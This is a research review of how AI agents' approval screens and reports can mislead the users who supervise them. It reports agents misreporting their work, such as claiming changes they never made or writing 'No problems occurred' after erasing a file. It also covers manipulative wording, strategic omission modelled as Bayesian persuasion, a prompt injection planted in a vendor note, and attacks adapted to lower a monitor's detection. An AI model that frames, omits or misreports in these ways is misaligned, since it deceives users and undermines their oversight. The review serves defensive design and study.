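In the control group, 11.3% of people accepted. Mild dark patterns raised that to 25.8%, and aggressive ones to 41.9%. Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild dark patterns than well-educated people. When dark patterns were present, the monthly price had little effect on how many people accepted, which suggests that people may not pay more attention when the stakes rise.

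Only the aggressive version made people angry. An agent's approval screen is much more likely to resemble the mild one, with a "recommended" label and a slightly awkward way to say no. If users react as these people did, the company behind the agent would see more approvals without more complaints.

The first experiment combined several techniques in each version, so it could not show which of them worked. A second, larger experiment tested them separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusal were the most effective. Loaded language, such as shaming people for refusing, had a moderate effect, as did claims that many others had accepted. Messages urging people to act at once had no measurable effect.

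This ranking suggests that a pushy tone is less dangerous than a question people misread. For example, an agent might ask "Stop keeping backups older than 12 weeks?" above two buttons marked "Cancel" and "Continue". "Continue" could mean deleting the old backups or continuing to keep them. A user in a hurry will guess, and the host will record a clear decision either way.

### Explanations written by a model

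Everyone in a given arm of Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment read the same text, but a model can write a new explanation for each request and defend it if the user asks a question. Two controlled experiments give some idea of how much this adds to the model's influence.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with an AI assistant. Some people talked to a neutral assistant that tried to help, while others talked to one with a hidden aim of moving them toward a worse option. One version of the manipulative assistant also had a set of psychological tactics to use. In the financial decisions, about 60% of people who talked to a manipulative assistant moved toward the harmful option, compared with about 36% of those who talked to the neutral one. In the emotional decisions,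 the figures were about 42% and 13%.

The model influenced people as much with the hidden aim alone as it did with the tactics added, which fits the earlier evidence that business goals in a system prompt increase dark patterns even when nobody asks for deception. But Sabour and colleagues gave their assistants an aim that worked against the user, and most deployed agents have no such instruction. The experiment measures how far a model can move people when it has such an aim, over a conversation much longer than the usual approval prompt.

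For *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing than Honest AI Systems* (2024), Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked nearly 1,200 people to judge whether news headlines were true. An AI system helped by labeling each headline true or false, but some labels were wrong. A wrong label with an explanation changed people's beliefs more than a wrong label alone, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Scoring well on a test of careful thinking did not reliably protect people from being misled. Explanations were less convincing when they did not logically support their own conclusion.

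That should worry developers who add a reason to each approval request to inform the user. A line such as "needed to complete the update" helps users understand a good request, but it probably also makes a bad one easier to accept. Readers of the headlines could have known something about the public events described, whereas a user who can't read a shell command has no independent way to check the agent's reason.

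People do notice some kinds of manipulative text. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users, aged 18 to 29, about 11 short scenarios based on real incidents. Each scenario came with two replies from an AI model, and participants did not know that exactly one of them contained a dark pattern. For each pair, the interviewer asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive, which reply the participant preferred, and why.

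| Pattern in the reply | Participants who recognized it |
|---|---|
| Unrequested promotion of particular products | 31 of 34 |
| Posing as a licensed professional | 29 of 34 |
| Unnecessary length and follow-up questions | 19 of 34 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 of 34 |

The first two break a rule that most people know. Flattery and length are harder to object to because they look like ordinary chatbot behavior, and some participants mistook a padded answer for a thorough one. Others focused on whether the reply answered the question and paid little attention to how. A few doubted their own judgment more than the model's.

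Shi and colleagues report an overall recognition rate of 83%, but they also report that each person recognized about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, which would be 68%. The differences between patterns are more useful than either total. Both totals are probably higher than they would be in daily use, because the interviewer asked directly about manipulation and participants could always compare the reply with a less manipulative one. One participant found a reply praising a decision to stop taking medication "heart-warming" until she read the alternative, and then felt deceived. Someone using an approval screen normally sees only one description and has nothing to compare it with.

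Participants recognized a dark pattern in 310 cases, and in 57 of those (18%) they still preferred the reply that contained it. Some enjoyed the praise, and others wanted the convenience.

### Working with a compromised agent

None of these people was supervising an agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) came closer with HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform on which 303 people did realistic jobs with an agent's help. The nine scenarios included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email, comparing travel options and evaluating code. Each person worked through three in about 40 minutes. In every scenario the researchers had tampered with the agent's information, memory or tools, so that it produced a biased or harmful result while appearing to work normally.

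Each person also received one of three warnings. Some saw a single notice at the start, and others saw a small reminder beside every reply. The rest got an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before going on.

After each task, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. They counted a "yes" or an "unsure" as perceiving the deception. To count as identifying it, a person also had to describe correctly what had gone wrong. Among people who saw only the opening notice, the perception rate was 8.6% and the identification rate was 2.7%.

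The first number includes anyone with a vague doubt, even about something harmless such as an odd phrase. The study had no group with an untampered agent, so it can't show how many of those doubts would have come up anyway. The second number is stricter and more relevant to approvals. A vague doubt may make a person hesitate, but they need to know which part is wrong to refuse that part and explain why.

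Li and colleagues describe both rates as shares of participants, but they also report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. The lower rates are therefore probably shares of completed tasks. If so, more than a quarter of participants became suspicious at least once, although they missed most of the attacks they saw.

Stronger warnings helped people notice suspicious output. They reported something unusual in 20.0% of cases with the reminders and 25.0% with the interrupting alerts, compared with 14.1% across all three groups. Correct identification reached 17.2% with the alerts. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so small differences between the groups mean little. Even with alerts that appeared precisely when the output was suspicious, people reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of cases.

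The benefit of alerts depended on how easily people could check the result. When alerts replaced the opening notice, perception rose from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches, but only from 7.9% to 15% for travel options and from 9.3% to 15% for email. A person can read over a letter in a minute, but checking a fare comparison means looking up the fares again, which is the work they had given the agent.

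Experts did no better than general users, and in some scenarios they did worse. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the technical professionals who had seen only the opening notice spotted anything, compared with 8.1% of general users. When it evaluated code, the rates were 9.1% and 13.5%. Li and colleagues argue that experts judge the quality of what an agent produces and assume the process behind it is sound. That is plausible, but the gaps amount to a handful of cases, so the data are better evidence that expertise failed to protect people than that it harmed them. Participants' confidence in their ability to spot problems didn't predict whether they would either, with perception rates of 8.9% among the less confident and 8.0% among the more confident.

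People who missed the deception in the HAT-Lab experiment often trusted AI systems more afterwards, and the increase was larger among those who had seen reminders or alerts. One IT professional wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These people treated a warning as evidence of a careful system. An approval screen could likewise reduce the scrutiny it is meant to encourage, if users assume that a system that asks before doing anything risky must be well designed. HAT-Lab did not test this, because its participants reviewed the agent's work and did not approve individual tool calls.

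### From shoppers to supervisors

An agent's user, unlike a shopper, set the task and knows its purpose. Someone who asked for a report to go to Dana can tell that a stranger's address is wrong by reading it, whatever color the button is. In HAT-Lab, people reported something unusual in 24.3% of cases where they rated the agent's output as inconsistent with their expectations, and in 6.9% of other cases. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because people gave the rating after the task and a low rating is nearly the same thing as noticing a problem. Still, an agent's user has expectations to compare the request with, while the people in Luguri and Strahilevitz's study had none about identity-theft plans.

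Delegation also lowers suspicion. Shoppers know that a shop wants a sale, but Li and colleagues suggest that people who have handed over a task stop asking whether an action is safe and start asking whether it is done. Refusing can also leave the user with a problem to solve. A shopper who declines a protection plan loses nothing, while a user who declines a tool call still has a full disk and may have to find another way to free up space.

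Users who are motivated to supervise an agent carefully may still be swayed by its interface. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues tested people on a realistic but fake streaming service. Dark patterns led participants to give up private information even when the researchers had told them to protect their privacy as much as possible and they had understood the instruction. Choosing privacy settings differs from approving an agent's tool calls, but these participants had a clear goal and were paying attention to it, which is about as much as anyone can ask of a user at an approval screen.

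Knowing the goal should therefore protect people most when an action clearly departs from it, as with a wrong recipient or an unexpected payment, and least when the danger is in the method. The user who wanted disk space knows that deleting old files is a reasonable way to get it, and the agent's request matches the task.

That user may also know something the agent does not, for instance that an auditor has asked for last spring's accounts. Whether they remember this can depend on the wording on the screen. "You will never again be able to restore a file from more than 12 weeks ago" is likely to remind them of the auditor's request, while "The 38 older ones will retire permanently" probably won't.

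## What the screen leaves out

The three requests to delete old backups described the same facts in different words, but an agent can also mislead a user by leaving facts out. "Send the third-quarter report to Dana?" is accurate even if the email also goes to the partners' list, and a user who wants Dana to have the report will probably approve it.

### Why missing facts are hard to notice

Omissions are harder for the user to catch than false statements. Suppose an agent is about to email a report to Dana and a second address. If the agent writes "Only Dana will receive this", anyone who looks at the tool call will see the second address and know that the description is wrong. "Send the report to Dana" doesn't contradict the tool call, so the user has to wonder who else will get the email, without any prompt on the screen. The user could ask dozens of questions like that about any action,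 and most of them would turn up nothing.

Automated checkers can also miss what a report leaves out. Yang and colleagues built one called FaithDetector, which picks out the claims in a coding agent's work report and compares each with the record of the work. In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers just asked it to find unfaithful claims. But FaithDetector checks only the claims the agent wrote, so it can catch an omission only if it makes one of those claims false. It can catch an unfinished form if the report says "All changes are in place", but not if the report never mentions the form and never claims the work is finished.

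Studies that rely on users' complaints miss omissions too. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.6% of 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what a developer wanted. It counted an episode only if the developer objected in the conversation, so it left out any that the developer never found out about.

An agent can't mention everything. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed, the median agent took 59 actions and made four claims in its final report. Even if each claim had described a different action, the report would have left out 55. The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading a file or running a command. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

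An approval screen that listed all 59 actions would not help much, because the user would have to find the one line that mattered. A fact belongs on the screen if knowing it would change some users' answers. For example, the screen should show a second recipient, but it can usually omit the names of the folders the agent searched.

### Six kinds of missing fact

Even a single action can have several consequences, and the user may need to know more than what the action is.

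| Missing fact | What the user reads | What the user doesn't learn | Where the fact can be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra recipient | Send the report to Dana | The partners' list gets a copy | The tool call |
| Side effect | Run the photo tool's installer | It changes settings that other programs use | The installer's code, or what happens when it runs |
| Irreversible step | Delete 38 old backups | No other copies exist | The user's storage |
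| Cost | Book the 9:40 flight for $180 | A checked bag costs another $45 | The airline's checkout page |
| Rejected alternative | Reinstall the database to fix the error | A restart might also fix it | The agent's record of its work, if anywhere |
| Uncertainty | Send Dana the current contract | The agent found two versions and guessed | The agent's record of its work, if anywhere |

Of the details an approval screen can leave out, an extra recipient is the easiest to recover, because the address is in the tool call and the host can display it whatever the agent wrote. The call doesn't include side effects or show whether the step is reversible. For example, whether a deletion is harmless or disastrous can depend on whether the computer has a second set of backups. A screen can also leave out the earlier steps that make a harmless-looking action harmful.

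The alternatives an agent rejected matter because users compare its proposal with whatever else they think they could do. Someone who sees only a request to reinstall the database will weigh it against leaving the database broken, so a risky repair can look reasonable. If the agent had mentioned that it could restart the database instead, most people would have tried that first.

Dropping one word can hide an agent's uncertainty from the user. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent was trying to find out why an application played no sound. According to an assessment it had delegated, one component *might* not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent wrote that the component produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data", although no test had isolated that component as the cause. If the agent had next asked for permission to replace it, the user would have thought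 the diagnosis was settled.

In another session, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the real application. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it. The test result was real, but the user needed to know that the test hadn't involved the real application. Yang and colleagues classified 339 disputed claims. In 56 of them, the agent treated a real but limited result as proof that something worked, and in another 25 it presented an unsupported explanation as an established cause.

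### How much a writer can gain by leaving things out

Economists have worked out how far someone can influence a decision by choosing what information to provide, even when all of it is true and the decision-maker is perfectly rational. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted, guilty or not. 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the result honestly.

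The prosecutor's best investigation implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that means 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and sees that the odds are even, but convicts all 60 because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge resolves a tie in the prosecutor's favor. An investigation that revealed everything would have led to 30 convictions.

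The same reasoning applies to an approval screen whose writer wants approvals. Suppose an agent makes 900 requests, of which 720 (80%) are good and 180 are harmful. Approving a good request is worth 1 to the user, approving a harmful one costs 9, and refusing is worth nothing either way. If *p* is the probability that a request is good, the average value of approving it is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 9 = 10*p* − 9.

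This is zero when *p* is 0.9, so the user approves only when at least 90% sure. Without information about individual requests, the user is 80% sure of each one and so refuses them all.

With full disclosure, the user approves the 720 good requests, refuses the rest, and earns 720 points. The agent's approval rate is 80%.

Now suppose the screen clearly shows when an action deletes files but never lists the people copied on an email. Of the 180 harmful requests, 100 would delete something important, and the user refuses those. The other 80, or 44%, would copy a confidential email to the wrong people, but they look fine, as do all 720 good requests. Each of the 800 requests that look fine therefore has exactly a 90% chance of being good, and the user approves them all.

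| What the screen discloses | Requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 720 (80%) | 0 | 720 |
| Deletions but not copied recipients | 800 (89%) | 80 | 720 − (80 × 9) = 0 |

Omitting copied recipients from the screen raises the approval rate by nine percentage points and leaves the user no better off than if they refused every request. The screen contains no false statements. The user even knows that it never lists copied recipients and how often this hides a problem, but can't tell which of the 800 requests are bad.

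The writer can't get a rational user to approve more requests than this. If 81 harmful requests looked fine, only 720 out of 801, or 89.9%, would be good, which is below the 90% the user requires, so the user would refuse them all. More generally, at least 90% of approved requests must be good, and only 80% of all requests are good, so the approval rate can't exceed 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 89%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the only constraint rational updating places on the writer is that the user's beliefs after seeing the screen must average to the user's belief beforehand. In this example, the user is 90% sure the request is good in eight-ninths of cases and certain it is harmful in the other ninth, which averages to an 80% belief that it is good.

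If the agent were more reliable and 855 of its 900 requests were good, the user would be 95% sure of each one before reading anything and would approve them all. The 45 harmful approvals would subtract 405 points, leaving 450 instead of the 855 available with full disclosure. The user would be better off than before, but a writer who wants approvals would have no reason to disclose anything, because any useful fact could only lead to refusals. Many real agents are probably in this position, since most of what they ask to do is fine.

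Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the writer chooses a rule for what to reveal before seeing the particular case, and then sticks to it. One of their examples is a school that decides to give only coarse grades. A fixed template fits this assumption well, because the developer decides once whether to include a line for copied recipients. A model that writes a new description for each request fits it less well. But Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that persuaders gain at least as much under this assumption as under any other rules of communication, so 89% is still the most a writer could get from a rational user with these values. The writer could get more from users who don't notice that a type of fact is missing.

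### Whether users treat silence as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published a more hopeful argument. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality on a scale from 1 to 5 and can either prove it or say nothing. A seller with a 5 will prove it. Buyers will then assume that a silent seller has at most a 4, and on average something lower, so a seller with a 4 does better by proving it too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, until only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak. Buyers who follow this reasoning assume the worst about any silent seller, so nearly every seller discloses.

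Milgrom (2008) later wrote an overview of the subject for a wider audience, *What the Seller Won't Tell You*. In one of its opening examples, a furnace salesman has a chart that compares lifetime costs, including the purchase price and fuel. A suspicious buyer might ask why the chart leaves out repairs. Similarly, a user reading an approval screen might notice that the agent could easily have written "no other recipients" and suspect the worst because it didn't.

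This reasoning works only if users know that the fact exists, that the agent knows it, and that the agent could have stated it in a form they could check. Copied recipients meet all three conditions. Side effects often don't, because the agent may not know about them either. The reasoning also fails when the template has no line for copied recipients, as in the example with 900 requests, because the line is then missing from good and bad emails alike.

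Users can also infer little from an omission when agents rarely mention what they didn't do. Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from agents' reports, only 5.3% were about something the agent hadn't done, such as changing a configuration file. If agents routinely wrote "no other recipients", a user might notice when the line was missing, but at the moment such lines are usually missing.

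Even when the conditions hold, many people don't draw the conclusion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game much like the seller's situation. One player saw a secret number and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other guessed the number and earned more the more accurate the guess was, while the first player earned more the higher it was.

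The first players disclosed good numbers and withheld bad ones. Without repeated feedback, many of the guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld. How much the first players withheld depended on how they expected the guessers to react, and on average those expectations were right.

The guessers in this game knew exactly which fact was missing, that the other player had it, and that the other player wanted a high guess. Users of an approval screen may know none of this. They also seldom get the feedback that makes people more skeptical. For example, the partners on the mailing list may never mention the report they weren't supposed to see.

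In a large experiment on StubHub, a website for reselling event tickets, some visitors saw prices that included all fees from the start, while others saw prices that left out the fees until checkout, a practice called drip pricing. Tom Blake and colleagues (2021) report in *Price Salience and Product Choice* that visitors who saw the fees only at checkout spent about 21% more and were about 14% more likely to complete a purchase. Delayed fees affected experienced users as well.

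Leaving the fees out for a few screens changed what buyers bought, even though all of them saw the total before they paid. This was perhaps partly because they had already chosen their seats and didn't want to start again. The result also fits Luguri and Strahilevitz's finding that hidden information was among the most effective dark patterns they tested.

An agent booking the $180 flight could produce the same effect by asking the user to approve the fare, filling in the passenger's details, and returning later with a $45 bag fee. Worse, it could treat the first approval as covering the bag and pay the fee without asking. The StubHub buyers at least had a second chance to refuse. But the site hid the fees on every ticket they compared, while an agent could look up the full price of every flight before asking the user anything. Whether it does depends on its instructions and on how its developer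 measures success.

### Approving a command without knowing its effects

The omissions so far involve facts that someone could have put on the screen. With computer commands, the agent and the user may both not know what a command will do. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from issue pages on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The reports covered 13 agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

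The reports included 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack, and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in the model, the host program and the user's review, and a report could have more than one cause. The user's review was a cause in 105 reports. In most of these, users had turned the prompts off, but in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects on files.

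Some of the commands were hard to read. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file outside the project. The approval screen showed a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement, and searched the result. The command changed one word in one file, so showing the old line next to the new one would have given the user all the important information in a form almost anybody could understand.

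A short command can be harder to judge than a long one. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but it runs whatever instructions are in the file `setup.py`, which could install a photo tool or erase a folder. Displaying the complete tool call wouldn't show which, because the instructions are in the file. The user would have to read that file, and perhaps other files it uses.

Asking the agent for a better description often won't help, because the agent often knows no more than the user. In 68% of the incidents and attacks for which the reports described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Irreversible steps deserve their own line on the screen, because 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved a loss that the user couldn't fully recover, and another 29% took considerable work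 to repair.

These percentages don't show how often agents cause damage, because people are much more likely to write a public report about a wiped drive than about a renamed file. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which sampled ordinary sessions, classified only 11 of its 16,118 episodes as damage that was hard to reverse, though its method would miss losses that users discovered later and never mentioned to the agent. The 31 reports also don't establish that a better screen would have changed the user's answer. Some people would have approved `python3 setup.py` whatever the screen said, because they were in a hurry or trusted the project.

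The researchers then built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files that records what each command does. It holds the agent's changes separately from the real files until the user accepts them. The user can let `python3 setup.py` run and then read a list of the files it added, changed, renamed or deleted, instead of having to guess its effects.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden, destructive side effects. In eight, the agent saw the list of changes, recognized the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent thought the changes were part of the job, but the user still had to decide on them. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as agents with the usual protections (99%) and needed less input from the user.

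The experiment suggests that agents sometimes leave out side effects only because nobody has shown them those effects. But the test was small, and the approach suits files better than most other things. YoloFS still has to ask before an agent reads a sensitive file, such as one containing a password, because the reading can't be undone. A sent email or a completed payment is equally hard to take back.

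### Descriptions that don't match the code

Coding agents also leave a large public record of descriptions that people used to decide whether to accept an agent's work. After changing code, an agent often opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add the changes to a project. The request has a title and a description, and a project maintainer accepts or rejects it. The agent usually writes the description, so a pull request works much like an approval screen. The record is unusually complete because the changes are also available to compare with the description.

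Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They scored how well each description matched the code, using three tests:

- whether the description's length suited the amount of code changed (30% of the score)
- whether the agent had really changed the types of file it mentioned, such as tests or documentation (40%)
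- whether the language suited the type of task, such as fixing a bug (30%)

Descriptions scoring below 0.61 out of 1 counted as serious mismatches. There were 406, or 1.7% of all descriptions. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

The score is imprecise. Two of the researchers read 600 pull requests and found that 74% of those the score flagged were real mismatches, and that it flagged 55% of all the real mismatches. If the same held for the whole collection, about 550 descriptions, or 2.4%, would be seriously wrong. This estimate is approximate because the 600 were not a simple random sample. For this count, the researchers treated partly accurate descriptions as accurate.

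The 1.7% that Gong and colleagues found for pull requests is far below the 37% that Yang and colleagues found for work reports, mainly because Yang and colleagues counted any report with at least one unsupported claim. A pull request could contain several such claims and still get a good score from Gong and colleagues if its length, file types and vocabulary looked right. The 1.7% is a reasonable estimate of how often a description is obviously wrong, but a poor one of how often it might mislead a careful reader.

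Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them (74% for Copilot), the agent claimed changes it hadn't made, while 22.0% left out significant changes and 18.8% contained only generic or unfinished text. Some of the false claims probably came from unfinished jobs rather than attempts to pass off missing work, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

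These figures probably undercount omissions, so they don't show that false claims are twice as common. The scoring method can detect a false claim directly, for instance when an agent says it added tests but changed no test files. It detects omissions mainly by the description's length, so it would miss a long, detailed description that skipped one important change. Even so, omissions were the largest category for *refactoring* (reorganizing code without changing what it does), at 40.5% of the mismatches. A maintainer who reads "tidy up the login code" has little reason to look for a change in who can log in.

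Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the seriously mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. The lower figure is weak evidence that reviewers usually catch the problem, because more than half of the mismatched requests came from Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Among the other four agents, they accepted about 62% of the mismatched requests and 82% of the rest. Some of the accepted code was no doubt fine despite its description. But the people reviewing those four agents' requests had technical knowledge and could see all the changes, and they still approved most of the requests whose descriptions had failed a fairly crude check.

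## Harm that shows only across several steps

An approval screen can describe an action completely and correctly without showing what it achieves in combination with earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

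The user has approved this auditor, the agent may send email, and the file has an ordinary name. Unlike a description that leaves out the partners' list, this request could include every detail of the tool call and still look fine, because the call contains only a file name and an address. To spot the harm, the user would have to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, which a reviewer can recognize only by connecting the request with earlier events. A *local* violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the tool call itself.

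### How permitted steps add up

Cumulative violations don't require an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

In another of their examples, an insurer requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 in losses over five years. An agent reads a document showing $210,000, checks the limit and goes ahead. A later document adds $75,000, but nothing repeats the check, so the customer gets an automatic quote.

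A correct total at the right moment is enough in both cases, but the harm is harder to catch when the steps involve judgment. Suppose the same insurer sends any application with three or more problems to a senior reviewer, and an agent finds four. In later steps, the agent reconciles two addresses, removes a loss that seems to be a duplicate, and dismisses a difference in floor area as too small to matter. One problem remains, so the application never reaches the senior reviewer. Any one of those decisions alone would have left three problems, enough to send it on. If the approval screen showed "1 open problem", the count would be accurate.

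Repeated summarizing can do similar damage. Even if each step accurately summarizes the previous step's summary, the last version may have little to do with the original application. An agent that writes its approval request from that version will pass the distortion on to the user.

Kurady and colleagues constructed these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such harm occurs. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on an openly available model and found that it broke a cumulative limit on the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs, although each action passed its own check. A guard that checked only whether actions fit the user's request made no measurable difference, but one that tracked how the actions combined stopped the violations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of violation they tested, so the risk varies by model.

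A warning about the final step can also come too late. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that shares a user's address while trying to book a restaurant. The booking fails, and the agent moves on to another restaurant that the user might have preferred. If the user refused at that point, the first restaurant would still have the address.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

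Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows how a request relates to what the agent has already done. It follows four principles:

- **Restate the user's intent.** The user's original restriction appears at the top, word for word.
- **Bind the review to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a record of the tool call, and the system checks again if they change after the review.
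- **Compose the consequence.** A short statement directly above the buttons connects the request with its history. For the invoices, it explains that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that approval would send it to the auditor.
- **Keep every claim checkable.** The statement links to the recorded events behind it, and the screen marks any gaps in the record as gaps.

The statement doesn't call the action a violation. The user has to compare it with "summary totals only" and decide.

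Software outside the agent's control produces the statement. It records every tool call with its actual arguments and effects, and tracks each file's *lineage*, meaning the sources the file came from. Whenever the agent writes a file after reading other material, the new file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent used:

ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input *k*)

If the agent reads raw invoice rows and then writes `report.csv`, the tracker lists the raw rows among the file's ancestors. When the agent asks to send the file, the monitor works out that the combined effect would be to send material derived from raw rows to the auditor, and compares this with the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". The monitor never reads the agent's description, so calling the file a summary wouldn't change the result.

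The inheritance rule is deliberately cautious, since a file inherits an ancestor even if none of the ancestor's contents survive in it. In the invoice example, a file of summary totals also descends from the raw rows, because the agent has to add them up. The monitor therefore can't distinguish the permitted file from the forbidden one by ancestry alone, and must also check what the agent did with the rows. The sentence about the attachment would be literally true of both files, so some users might refuse a legitimate request.

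Cautious labels also spread. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used simulations to study this "label creep", in which more and more material counts as sensitive and the system becomes less useful. Better system design reduced label creep but couldn't fully prevent it. The remaining option is to let the system remove labels, for instance by no longer treating totals as raw data, but then somebody has to decide when that is safe.

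### What 80 reviewers approved

To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about requests that broke the user's restrictions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with workflows of up to 12 steps. The main measure was the *unsafe approval rate*, the share of forbidden requests that volunteers approved.

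| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt with a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Original restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

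Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger. The second difference is the better test of the ledger's design, because the ledger and the log differed only in how they arranged the same facts.

That last step is uncertain. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the ledger, a difference of half a request per person. A different group of only 20 people used each screen, so a few unusually careful reviewers could have produced that difference. Twelve decisions by one person are also less informative than single decisions by 12 people. After adjusting for these and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase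 of 3.8. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 90% chance that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals at all. They hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

Reviewers approved 37 fewer unsafe requests and seven fewer legitimate ones with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. That is a good tradeoff when half of all requests are unsafe, but the lost legitimate work would matter more in ordinary use, where violations are much rarer. Legitimate approvals fell only from 105 with the log to 103 with the ledger, though the adjusted interval for this change runs from a loss of 10.9 points to a gain of 7.5.

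Reviewers took about five seconds less per decision with the ledger than with the log, though the interval for this difference only narrowly excludes zero. Workload was about the same. Reviewers also answered more comprehension questions correctly with the ledger (81.7% against 76.7%), but that difference is uncertain too. Both screens took at least twice as long as the conventional prompt, which is a lot for someone who gets dozens of requests in a session.

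With the ledger, unsafe approvals fell by 8.8 points for cumulative violations and 7.5 for local ones. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with either screen. The ledger should help most with cumulative violations if it works by connecting events for the reviewer, but these results would look much the same if it were simply easier to read. The groups are too small to settle the matter. The best evidence that connecting events helps comes from the 12-step workflows, where reconstructing the history from a log takes the most work and unsafe approvals fell from 20 of 60 to 13. For long chains, Hossain and colleagues suggest showing a step-by-step derivation or a small diagram instead of a single statement.

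### Where the monitor fails

Everyone who used the ledger in this study saw correct statements. In a real product, the monitor would have to find the violations itself. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 violations, five variants of each of 24 scripted attacks. It flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. It caught 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. On 120 legitimate actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

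They also removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered. Without lineage tracking, it caught 60.0% of cumulative violations, and without any memory of earlier steps, 20.0%. When it could no longer compare actions with the user's restriction, it caught 37.5% and raised three times as many false alarms, so generic warnings about sensitive files work much less well than checking actions against what the user asked for.

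Attacks adapted to the monitor lowered its detection of cumulative violations to 75.0%, and incomplete records lowered it to 63.8%. Incomplete records are probably the more common problem, since many real tools don't report everything they do.

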